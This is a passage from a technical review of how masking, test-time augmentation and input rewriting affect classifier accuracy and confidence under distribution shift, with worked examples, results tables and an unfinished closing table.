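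Without the entropy term, the error rate jumped on some corruptions, while any positive weight on the term kept the method stable. The entropy term alone also failed, because the network's features for different classes overlapped. A working version of the method therefore has to reward confidence on every image, whether or not the answer is right, so its low error rates are not evidence that its confidence is calibrated.

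## The objection that masked copies are themselves unfamiliar inputs

A photograph masked with a grey square is a shifted input unless the training data contained such squares. Masking therefore checks the network's answer on one picture by running it on many less familiar ones. When the output changes, the mask may have hidden evidence, which is what the user wants to know, or the network may have reacted to the square itself.

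Suppose the logits for the fire engine photograph are 5 for "fire engine", 2 for "bus" and 0 for "crossword puzzle". The probability of "fire engine" is then 94.6%. Covering the lights with a square lowers the "fire engine" logit to 4, which on its own would reduce the probability to 86.7%. But if the square's hard edges also raise the logit for "crossword puzzle" to 4.5, the probability of "fire engine" drops to 35.9% and "crossword puzzle" becomes the top prediction. Most of that drop comes from the edges of the square rather than the loss of the lights, but the output alone doesn't show this.

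Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, raise the same objection to methods that explain a classifier's answer by hiding parts of the picture. They argue that networks give overconfident answers on the masked copies, which makes the explanations unreliable. This can also mislead a reliability check, because an answer can survive when the evidence for it is hidden or change when that evidence is still visible.

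### Confident answers from almost nothing

Deleting a word from a sentence leaves no hole to fill, so text is a cleaner test of whether confidence falls as evidence disappears. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, defined the importance of a word as the confidence the network loses without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

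Here $y$ is the network's original answer, $f$ is the probability it gives that answer, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$. They kept deleting the least important words as long as the answer stayed the same.

They did this for questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences where the network judges whether the second follows from the first. On average, only 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words remained, respectively. For example, when they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the network still picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Over all the examples, confidence fell slightly on the paragraph and sentence tasks and rose on the picture task.

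When the questions were shortened, people's scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 on the paragraphs and from 76% to 41% on the pictures. The comparison makes the networks look a little worse than they are, because the paragraph or picture was left whole and may have suggested an answer by itself. The networks are also much older than today's language models, so these numbers may not apply to current systems.

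Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a similar search on CIFAR-10 pictures. They repeatedly removed the pixel whose loss reduced confidence least, until 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) remained, and replaced the rest with zeros. For comparison, they also kept a random 5%. These are the results for a 20-layer ResNet:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
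|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 92.5% |
| Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | 92.5% |
| Whole pictures | Random 5% | 10.0% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% |

Four people who saw only the chosen pixels classified 19.2% of the pictures correctly on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

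They conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns, because a new network trained only on those pixels had almost the same accuracy on test pictures as the first network. But the search chose pixels, in both the training and test pictures, to maximise the first network's confidence in its own answer. The choice of pixels may therefore encode that answer, and a new network could learn to decode it. The accuracy result fits both explanations.

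The pixels also depend heavily on the network. One ResNet-18 had 94.8% accuracy on the pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet-18, trained separately, had only 25.8% accuracy on them. This favours deep ensembles, because their separately trained networks have different quirks, while predictions on masked copies all share the quirks of one network. Carter and colleagues found that an ensemble needs more pixels than its members do to reach the same confidence.

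### Agreement without the object

Test-time augmentation doesn't search for the worst mask, and on a random 5% of pixels the ResNet did no better than guessing. Ordinary masks therefore probably rarely produce confident answers from scattered, meaningless pixels. A bigger concern is that the evidence for a class can lie outside the object. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that 9% of the pixels were enough, on average, for Inception-v3 to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the border. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table.

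A mask that slides over the traffic light would leave most of the sky visible, so the classifier would probably still label every copy "traffic light". That would show that the label doesn't depend on any one square. It wouldn't show that the label depends on the traffic light, because a photograph of a similar sky without one could get the same label on every copy.

Another of their results supports masking. On CIFAR-10, they looked for the smallest set of pixels that kept confidence above a threshold, and these sets were larger for right answers than for wrong ones. This held at every threshold they tried, and on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures. The result is more striking because the network was less confident when it was wrong, which should have made the sets for wrong answers larger. Mistakes seem to rest on less evidence than right answers, as the case for masking assumes.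 But a small set of pixels can be spread across the whole picture, so that no single square would cover it. Finding the set also takes a long search for each picture, and a few hundred fixed masks don't measure its size.

### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

Masking can also change a classifier's answer when the visible part of the image still contains plenty of evidence for the original one. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. A ResNet-50 that had correctly classified a picture of a flatworm classified masked versions as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. With half the squares blacked out at random, its predictions across the whole test set shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as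 maze, crossword puzzle and carton, an effect they call missingness bias.

A scatter of black squares looks like a crossword, so the answer makes some sense as a description of the masked picture, but it is useless as a test of the flatworm answer. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's answers had little connection to its original ones, as measured by distance in a dictionary of related concepts. Its answers changed quickly even when the team removed the least important squares first. Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes had the same problem.

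Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much of the damage comes from the mask itself. They blacked out a growing share of each picture, from none to all of it, and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all the steps. Accuracy averaged 34.0% when they removed the most important squares first and only 18.1% when they removed squares at random. If lost evidence were the main cause, removing the most important squares first should have done the most harm. Those squares tend to lie together and form one dark area, while random squares form a maze-like grid.

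The colour of the fill can also favour particular classes. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the birds in their pictures, the ResNet often classified prairie grouse as black grouse and bee-eaters as kites or vultures. The mask's outline can have the same effect, since a black region shaped like sunglasses is good evidence for sunglasses even when every pixel of them is hidden. To measure the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which kept the hidden area the same but destroyed the outline. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with black and grey fills was similar for both masks, even though only the original mask hid the whole object. Its outline and colour had probably made up for much of the loss.

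So predictions on the masked copies can agree on an answer caused by the mask itself, or disagree about a picture the network would otherwise classify correctly. This effect is probably minor in the Taipei group's method because the sliding block is so small, but enlarging the block to hide more evidence would also increase it. One large block is likely to be better than many small ones, since Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares.

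### What to put in the hole

Filling a masked region with zeros can make it black or grey. Zero is black in an image file, but software usually rescales the values before the image enters a network so that the average colour becomes zero. Zeros filled in after rescaling are therefore grey. Grey is the better choice for a convolutional network. In the random-order test, Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet averaged 24.0% accuracy with grey squares and 18.1% with black ones.

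Grey masks still cause trouble because a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and many of them respond to edges. The colour changes abruptly at the border of a grey square, so the filters there respond strongly. Later layers combine these responses and spread them over a larger area.

A vision transformer splits an image into squares and turns each one into a token. If a mask lines up with these squares, no filter crosses its border, but the masked squares still become tokens that the network can use. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out squares caused much less bias in a small transformer than in a ResNet-50, and that leaving out the masked squares' tokens reduced the bias further.

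Jain and colleagues tried filling the hidden part with one random colour for each picture, and with a different random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those with black. Blurring the hidden part worked better because it makes no hard edges, but it doesn't remove the evidence. Even when they blurred a whole picture, a person could often still roughly tell what it showed. If an answer stays the same after blurring, it may just depend on the broad shapes and colours that remain.

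Inpainting, in which a second network fills the masked region with plausible content, is more controversial. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends both inpainting and blurring because a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that an inpainting network may restore what the mask removed. If the mask hides a dog's snout, for example, the network will probably paint a snout there. Qiu and colleagues add that inpainting is slow and that even a convincing result may not resemble the training data.

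Filling the masked regions with an inpainting network would make the copies more realistic, but they would test the classifier's answer less, which seems to rule out inpainting for a reliability check. If the network recognises a fire engine, it will paint the masked lights back in, and the classifier will then repeat its first answer.

| Fill | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
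| Black | Strong response at the edges | Black tokens remain, with a smaller effect |
| Grey | Constant inside, but the edges remain | Grey tokens remain |
| Random colours | About as much bias as black | Noisy tokens remain |
| Blur | Less bias, but some evidence stays | Some evidence stays |
| Inpainting | Few artificial edges, but may restore the evidence | May restore the evidence |
| Nothing | Needs changes to every layer | Leave out the tokens |

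Leaving out tokens is the cleanest option for a transformer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked pictures that transformers still classified correctly this way, while a ResNet-50 chose plausible but wrong classes. It describes the method as free of missingness bias, but Jain and colleagues measured a large reduction in the bias, not its absence. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, so a network could in principle infer the hole's outline from the missing positions. A hole shaped like sunglasses might therefore still be informative.

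Another option is to keep a crude fill but give less weight to copies that look strange. Qiu and colleagues do this with an "inlier score", which measures how well a copy's features match the closest class, on a scale where the unmasked picture scores 1 and a completely grey picture scores 0. If the match is 0.8 for the unmasked picture, 0.2 for the grey one and 0.5 for a masked copy, the copy scores 0.5. A probability of 0.9 on that copy would then count as 0.45.

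This makes sense for explanations but has two weaknesses as a reliability check. The original picture always scores 1, even if it is a page of static. And if a copy matches every class poorly because the mask hid the object, the score gives the least weight to one of the most informative copies.

### Masking every layer

A convolutional network can't leave out part of a picture, because its filters need a complete grid of values. Balasubramanian and Feizi's solution, layer masking, comes close to doing so without any retraining. It repeats these steps at each layer:

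1. Set all hidden values to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band just inside the edge of the hole with the average of the neighbouring visible values. The band is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Run the layer as usual.
4. Make a new mask for the output. A position counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible value.

Near the end, a network like ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions. Layer masking averages only over the visible ones. If half the positions are visible with a value of 2 and the rest are zero, the ordinary average is 1 and the layer masking average is 2.

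The narrow band matters most. Averaged over several ways of dividing up and hiding the picture, accuracy was 44.0% with a grey fill, 45.0% with layer masking but no band, and 56.0% with the full method. The abrupt edge therefore seems to cause much of the problem.

Layer masking kept the ResNet-50's accuracy above 70% with up to half the squares removed at random. Its average accuracy in the random-order test rose from 24.0% with grey to 57.7%. Removing the most important squares first now did more harm than removing random ones, as expected, and gave an average accuracy of 48.4%.

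The 70% accuracy with half the picture hidden isn't directly comparable to the roughly 76% that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets on unmasked ImageNet pictures, because the test pictures were almost certainly easier than ImageNet as a whole. When the pair hid the least important regions first, accuracy averaged 80.6% over all amounts of masking. Accuracy without masks was therefore probably well above 76%, so hiding half the picture probably lowered it by well over six points. The comparison between the fills is still fair, because the pair used the same pictures for all of them.

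Unlike ordinary masking, layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers. It also solves only part of the problem. It makes the network's answer a better guide to what the visible part of the image supports, but if the visible sky supports "traffic light", the answer will still be "traffic light".

### Training on masked pictures

If masked pictures cause trouble because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half the squares blacked out at random and kept the other settings the same. Masking then changed its answers much less often. Retraining made little difference to a transformer that leaves out tokens, which suggests that masked pictures were already familiar enough for it.

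Balasubramanian and Feizi compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one whose training included grey patches. The table gives averages over all amounts of masking, with squares hidden in random order. "Same answer" is the share of pictures whose answer stayed the same after masking.

| Fill | Accuracy, ordinary | Same answer, ordinary | Accuracy, trained with grey | Same answer, trained with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
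| Black | 18.1% | 19.3% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Grey | 24.0% | 25.3% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 62.2% |

A plain grey fill does better than layer masking when the network was trained with grey patches. The same was true of MobileNet and EfficientNet, which were also trained with them. Anyone masking pictures at test time should therefore check what the network's training included and use a matching fill. Some of the improvement may come from other changes in the training recipe. Predictions for some classes, including sunglasses, also remained sensitive to the outline of the mask.

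Training with missing pixels can improve robustness more generally. Carter and colleagues set a random 20% of pixels to zero during both training and testing, without averaging predictions over masked copies. The 20-layer ResNet's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 92.5% to 91.0%, but on corrupted ones it rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. Two other designs gained 5 and 6 percentage points on corrupted pictures. The networks also needed more pixels to reach a given confidence, so they overinterpreted less.

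Training with masks clearly helps defences against adversarial patches, because these defences rely on masked copies getting the same label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) masks every training picture and then applies an existing two-step procedure. If all the masked copies of a sign get the same label, that label is the answer. If one copy gets a different label, the procedure keeps that copy's mask and adds each of the other masks in turn. If that copy's label stays the same under every second mask, it becomes the answer, because the first mask probably covered the attacker's patch. Otherwise, the majority label is the answer. A certificate requires the right label under every pair of masks, which is presumably easier to achieve after training on masked pictures. The training can't invalidate the guarantee, because the guarantee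 depends only on the labels the copies get.

However, more agreement between copies doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to detect. Suppose right answers stay the same on 60% of masked copies and wrong answers on 30%. If training raises these figures to 95% and 60%, disagreement becomes a slightly better warning of a mistake. If it raises them to 95% and 90%, the copies almost always agree, even when the answer is wrong, and the warning nearly disappears. In the table, grey masks left 25.3% of answers unchanged before training and 74.6% after it, but these figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the warning improved or weakened. The Taipei group suggests that familiarity with masks may have made its copies less informative on CIFAR-10.

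At least some of this is to be expected, because training with masks normally keeps the original label, whatever the mask hides. If a mask covers the whole traffic light, predicting "traffic light" still lowers the loss, even though the only evidence left is the sky. Training then reinforces the reliance on background that masking should expose. Carter and colleagues' scattered missing pixels avoid this problem because they never hide a whole object, but large squares can.

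Feng and colleagues trained for the opposite response. They collected the shortened questions and sentences from their search and trained the network to be as uncertain as possible on them, while it continued to learn from ordinary examples:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Training maximises this sum. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs $x$, the second rewards high entropy $H$ on shortened inputs $\tilde{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After this training, accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. On the paragraph task, the search could shorten questions only to an average of 5.0 words, compared with 2.3 before, and people's score on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

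This is closer to what a reliability check needs, because the network learns to lower its confidence when the evidence is gone. However, the useful examples were the ones on which the network was wrongly confident, and finding them took a computationally intensive search through the training data. When Feng and colleagues instead deleted random words, down to the same lengths, the training had no such benefit.

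## Whether averaging over altered copies corrects more answers than it spoils

Altered copies of an input can mislead a network, but averaging over them may still improve its answers overall. Accuracy measures only the net effect. If averaging corrects five answers in a hundred and spoils four, accuracy rises by one percentage point, even though four of the nine changes were for the worse.

Shanmugam and colleagues counted both the answers that averaging corrected and those it spoiled. They made 30 copies of each picture by combining two orientations (the picture and its mirror image), five crops (the centre and the four corners) and three scales (the original, 4% larger and 10% larger), and averaged each network's logits over the copies. They tested four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The networks' original training had included mirrored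 and randomly cropped pictures.

Averaging raised accuracy in nearly every case. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, although a little over a third of the labels that changed became wrong. By these figures, averaging corrected the labels of between 3% and 4% of the images and spoiled those of about 2%.

### Roses and bougainvilleas

Some of the spoiled answers are wrong only because of how ImageNet labels its pictures. In one example, a picture of a palace with a dome is labelled "palace", but the averaged prediction is "dome", which is also an ImageNet class. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so whether the change counts as a correction or a mistake depends on which object the label names. The same happens when a piano and a trombone appear in one picture.

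Other changes are real mistakes. A leatherback turtle differs from a terrapin partly in size, so enlarging the picture makes the two easier to confuse. A close-up of an Egyptian cat shows mostly fur, and the network classifies it as a tabby.

Flowers-102 has no overlapping labels, which makes the effect of cropping easier to see. Averaging improved accuracy most for roses, which the network often confused with flowers of a similar colour or shape. A crop keeps the petal texture that sets roses apart. Accuracy fell most for bougainvilleas, because many crops miss the small white stamen that distinguishes them.

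A plain average treats all copies alike, so Shanmugam and colleagues tried learning how much each copy should count. The score for class $k$ becomes

$$g_k(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_{m,k}\, z_{m,k}$$

where $M$ is the number of copies, $z_{m,k}$ is the logit for class $k$ on copy $m$, and $\theta_{m,k}$ is a weight that can't be negative. A simpler version uses one weight per copy for all classes. In both versions, the weights are the ones that minimise log loss on labelled pictures.

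Suppose the centre crop of a bougainvillea gives logits of 3 for "bougainvillea" and 2 for "mallow", and each of the four corner crops gives 1 and 3. Averaging the five crops equally gives 1.4 and 2.8, so the answer is "mallow". With a weight of 0.8 on the centre and 0.05 on each corner, the scores are 2.6 and 2.2, and the answer is "bougainvillea". The same weights would mostly ignore useful views of a rose, so separate weights for each class can help.

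| Pictures | Network | Single run | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small network | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |

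Shanmugam and colleagues report a gain of up to 2.5 percentage points from their method. Its advantage over a plain average depends heavily on the dataset. Across all four networks, the advantage was about 1 point on Flowers-102 and zero on ImageNet, where the method had only about 25 labelled pictures per class to learn from. The method also assumes that the labelled pictures resemble the ones the network will be used on, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't know what shift to expect.

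The team also tried a larger set of 128 copies, most of them made with alterations that the networks hadn't trained on. Plain averaging over this set raised accuracy by less on ImageNet, between 0.3 and 1.3 points, and lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 1 point. The learned weights were high for crops, small movements and blur, but consistently zero for changes in contrast and brightness, for shearing, and for cut-outs, which hide part of the picture. Cut-outs are the closest thing in this experiment to masked copies, and accuracy was highest when they were ignored. They might still be useful as a check on confidence, which the weights don't measure.

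### When averaging does damage

In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) reports much worse results on medical images. Medeiros trained four classifiers on each of three datasets: slides of bowel tissue (PathMNIST), photographs of skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and microscope images of blood cells (BloodMNIST). The copies combined flips, small rotations and crops with blur and changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy before and after averaging over 50 copies.

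| Network | Tissue | Skin | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Fully connected | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although some drops were tiny. The only gain was 1.6 points for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions, or about 32 of 2,005 test pictures. Taking a majority vote or giving confident copies more weight made little difference.

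Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation. During training, a normalisation layer records the average and spread of each signal. At test time it subtracts the stored average and divides by the stored spread. Suppose a signal has a stored average of 10 and a spread of 2. A value of 12 then becomes +1. If blurring the picture lowers that value to 9, it becomes −0.5, and a ReLU after the layer turns it into zero, so the next layer no longer receives the signal.

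The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Logistic regression and the fully connected network have no batch normalisation, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, not much less than the ResNet-18's 10.0. Medeiros also recalculated the stored values from the altered copies. This cut the ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3 when ten copies were averaged with the original, as the explanation predicts. On tissue slides, it made the results worse.

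A broader explanation is that the networks had apparently trained only on unaltered pictures. If so, the altered copies were unfamiliar to every part of the network, with or without batch normalisation.

The way accuracy changes with the number of copies supports this. For the ResNet-18 on tissue slides, replacing the original with one altered copy cut accuracy by up to 43 points. Averaging over 50 copies recovered about 11 of those points, leaving a loss of 31.6.

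A small example shows why this pattern points to bias (errors in a consistent direction) more than variance (errors that differ randomly from copy to copy). Suppose there are 100 pictures and two possible classes. On 70 of the pictures, a random copy gets the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30, only 20% of the time. With one copy per picture, about 42 + 6 = 48 answers are right. A majority vote over 25 independent copies gets about 59 right. Adding more copies brings the number closer to 70 but not above it, because most copies of the other 30 pictures are wrong. If the network got 90 right on the unaltered pictures, averaging over altered copies would therefore get at least 20 fewer right, however many copies were used.

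Medeiros states in the abstract that the damage worsens with more copies, but describes a partial recovery in the main text. The reported numbers fit the recovery better, at least for the ResNet-18 on tissue slides.

These results probably exaggerate the danger for ordinary photographs. The pictures are only 28 by 28 pixels, so even a 15-degree rotation changes many pixel values. The networks were also trained from scratch, whereas Shanmugam and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet with crops and flips. Another difference is that the 50 copies did not include the original picture. Adding it cut the small convolutional network's loss on tissue slides from 37.0 points to 8.6 with only one altered copy. With ten or more altered copies, the original has too little weight to help much.

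### Copies that undo the shift

All the results so far are for familiar inputs. Averaging can help more on shifted inputs if some of the copies reverse the shift.

In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on SI-Score, a set of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds and rotated. A ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of these pictures correctly in a single run and 54.9% when it averaged over 16 evenly spaced rotations. For a vision transformer, averaging raised accuracy from 38.8% to 49.5%. Both gains are several times larger than the ResNet-50's 1.1-point gain on ordinary ImageNet pictures, though the copies there were crops and flips rather than rotations.

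Averaging can give the right answer even when most of the 16 copies still show the object at a strange angle. Suppose the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on two nearly upright copies and 0.1 on the other 14. The right class then averages 0.20, and it wins if the remaining probability is spread over so many wrong classes that none of them reaches that average. If the classifier instead gave the same wrong class 0.3 on all 14 copies, that class would average at least 0.26 and win.

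This gain probably doesn't carry over to the fog, blur and noise of ImageNet-C, because cropping or flipping a photograph doesn't remove them the way rotating it can correct a tilt.

If only a few copies are useful, it makes sense to look for the best one. Lindner and colleagues do this with an out-of-distribution score, a number that is low for inputs like the training data. Their best method on SI-Score works as follows:

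1. Run the network on training pictures and store their internal features.
2. Rotate the test picture to 17 evenly spaced angles and run the network on each copy.
3. For each copy, measure the average distance from its features to the nearest stored features of the class the network predicts for it.
4. Keep the copy with the smallest distance and use its prediction as the answer.

This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 60.7%, almost 6 points above averaging. Choosing the rotation by a score computed from the logits gave only 48.3%, practically the same as a single run. Similarly, when Shanmugam and colleagues took the highest logit for each class over their 128 copies, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.0%. A network can produce large logits for a strange copy, so the copy with the most confident prediction isn't necessarily the most useful.

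*Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proposes a related method that samples a transformation at random, favoring those that make the input look typical, then classifies the transformed input. It discusses using the classifier's own confidence to judge what looks typical. The weak result for logits on SI-Score is a reason for caution about that choice.

Choosing a transformation helps only if the most typical-looking version still fits the true label. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a low score favours typical poses, which aren't always correct.

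The search can also spoil answers on inputs that needed no correction. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, always choosing a transformation gave 64.4% accuracy on the original test pictures, well below the accuracy of the network on its own. To avoid this, the team added a gate that replaces an input only if its score is above a threshold and the transformed version scores lower. The gate restored most of the lost accuracy but left some rotated or distorted inputs uncorrected.

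The method also requires knowing what kind of shift to expect. The team tuned its settings for SI-Score on rotated ImageNet pictures. Someone who knows that inputs will be rotated can often train on rotated examples instead. On EMNIST characters that the team had rotated, stretched and slanted, a network trained on such examples reached 82.1%, while the search reached 56.1%. The search is mainly useful when retraining isn't an option.

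### Rewriting text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small crop or rotation. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it's harder to make copies that keep the label.

Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, used a network that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They made altered copies of each comment by inserting, deleting or replacing one random word, then averaged the logits for the copies with those for the original. Accuracy usually fell with one altered copy, but rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a baseline of 92.3% with four copies made by the same kind of edit. Sixteen copies from four kinds of edit added very little. Changing individual letters didn't help, probably because it can turn a word into an unrelated one.

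O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, gave a language model 16 examples of the classifier's training data and asked it to rewrite the whole of each test input in the same style. The aim was to make unfamiliar inputs look like the training data. The classifier then combined its predictions for the original and four rewrites.

The experiments used three models. BERT and T5 were trained for each task, while Falcon, a larger language model, received examples in its prompt. For sentiment, the familiar inputs were Amazon reviews and the unfamiliar ones came from three other collections. For toxicity, the familiar inputs were comments on news sites. For news topics, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles rewritten as social media posts. The table gives the change in accuracy from in-context rewriting, in percentage points.

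| Classifier | Inputs | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Familiar | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| BERT | Unfamiliar | +5.1 | +7.2 | +1.2 |
| T5 | Familiar | +0.7 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| T5 | Unfamiliar | +1.7 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Falcon | Familiar | −0.1 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Falcon | Unfamiliar | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Rewriting improved BERT and T5 more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones in every task, but it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on the unfamiliar ones. On sentiment, BERT's accuracy was 90.4% on familiar reviews and 52.1% on unfamiliar texts, and rewriting raised the second figure to 57.2%.

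O'Brien and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit less. Falcon is weak evidence for this on two of the tasks. Its accuracy on familiar comments was 17.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and its accuracy on news was close to guessing. On sentiment, where Falcon did well on familiar reviews, rewriting lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar texts by 3 points.

Averaging over copies with replaced words can improve accuracy on familiar inputs without improving it under distribution shift. In toxicity detection, it raised BERT's accuracy on familiar comments from 88.5% to 89.9%, in line with Lu and colleagues' result on similar data, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar comments from 53.9% to 52.7%.

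Part of the benefit from rewriting may come from the rewriting model's own understanding of the text. When asked to detect toxicity itself, that model got 71.8% of the unfamiliar comments right, compared with 61.1% for BERT with its rewrites. But on sentiment the rewriting model scored 50.6%, below BERT's 57.2%, so its own ability doesn't explain all the gains.

Rewriting also affects some labels more than others. When BERT classified comments by toxicity, only non-toxic comments benefited, perhaps because a rewrite that softens an insult removes the evidence of toxicity.

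Rewriting every input takes a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues tried rewriting only those for which BERT's output had high entropy. On unfamiliar sentiment data, they rewrote 57% of the inputs and kept 4.3 points of the 5.1-point gain from rewriting them all. Like the gate for rotated pictures, this method saves computation by skipping the easier inputs.

### Several resolutions as a defence

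An attacker can look for a small change to a picture that makes a network answer wrongly, but a change that works at one resolution might fail at others. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. The defence makes copies of each CIFAR picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and other small random changes, and resizes them all to the same size. The network receives all four together as one input with 12 colour channels.

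The network has to train on these stacked inputs and classifies them in one run, so this is not quite test-time augmentation. The defence also combines predictions from several of the network's internal layers, using a rule based on high-ranking scores instead of the mean so that one very confident layer can't determine the answer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that about 72% of answers on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 stayed correct under a standard set of attacks. Most successful defences rely on training with attacked pictures, but this one does not.

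An independent test found far less protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attacks. Attacks designed for this defence reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%. The random changes and the combination rule had made harmful alterations harder to find, but most of them still existed.

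Fort discovered a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted. The lower figures above come from the corrected version, which used 100 test pictures.

A set of random copies can therefore look robust against an attack that isn't designed for it. The certified voting methods avoid this problem by counting the copies that a patch can't affect, but the multi-resolution defence has no such guarantee.

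### What averaging needs in order to help

Averaging corrects an answer when the network misclassifies the original input but the copies, taken together, favour the right class, and it spoils one when the original answer is right but the copies favour a wrong class. Whether it corrects more answers than it spoils depends on how the copies were made and how well the network can classify them.

The altered copies have to preserve the features that identify the image's class. A crop of a rose still shows rose petals, but a crop of a bougainvillea may lose its identifying feature. If most copies lack that feature, no method of combining them can fully make up for the loss. Because some alterations harm only certain classes, overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls for those classes.

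Training on similar alterations also seems to help, which would explain much of the difference between the ImageNet and medical results. It isn't strictly necessary, since the toxicity classifier used by Lu and colleagues had trained without altered text, and plain averaging over the larger set of 128 copies still produced small gains on ImageNet. The network's accuracy on individual copies matters more directly, and anyone with some labelled examples can measure it. A drop of 43 points on a single copy is a clear warning, but averaging several copies may still help if the drop is slight.

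Errors also have to differ from copy to copy. Lu and colleagues measured how often the altered copies of a comment agreed. The overlap between copies was about 0.51 when an edit corrected a mistake, but only 0.23 when the edit spoiled a right answer. Averaging therefore tended to keep the helpful changes and cancel out the harmful ones.

When a small mask slides across an image, neighbouring positions hide many of the same pixels, so the network is likely to make the same mistake on both copies. Averaging over 625 such copies may cancel few more errors than averaging over a much smaller number of copies whose masks are farther apart.

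## Whether the lowered confidence tells right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a classifier labels ten shifted inputs with 95% confidence each and gets six right. Its confidence is 35 points too high, so its ECE is 0.35. Two hypothetical methods change only the confidence. Method A lowers it to 60% for every answer. Method B lowers it to 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones.

| | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Errors among the six most confident | Brier score |
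|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.363 |
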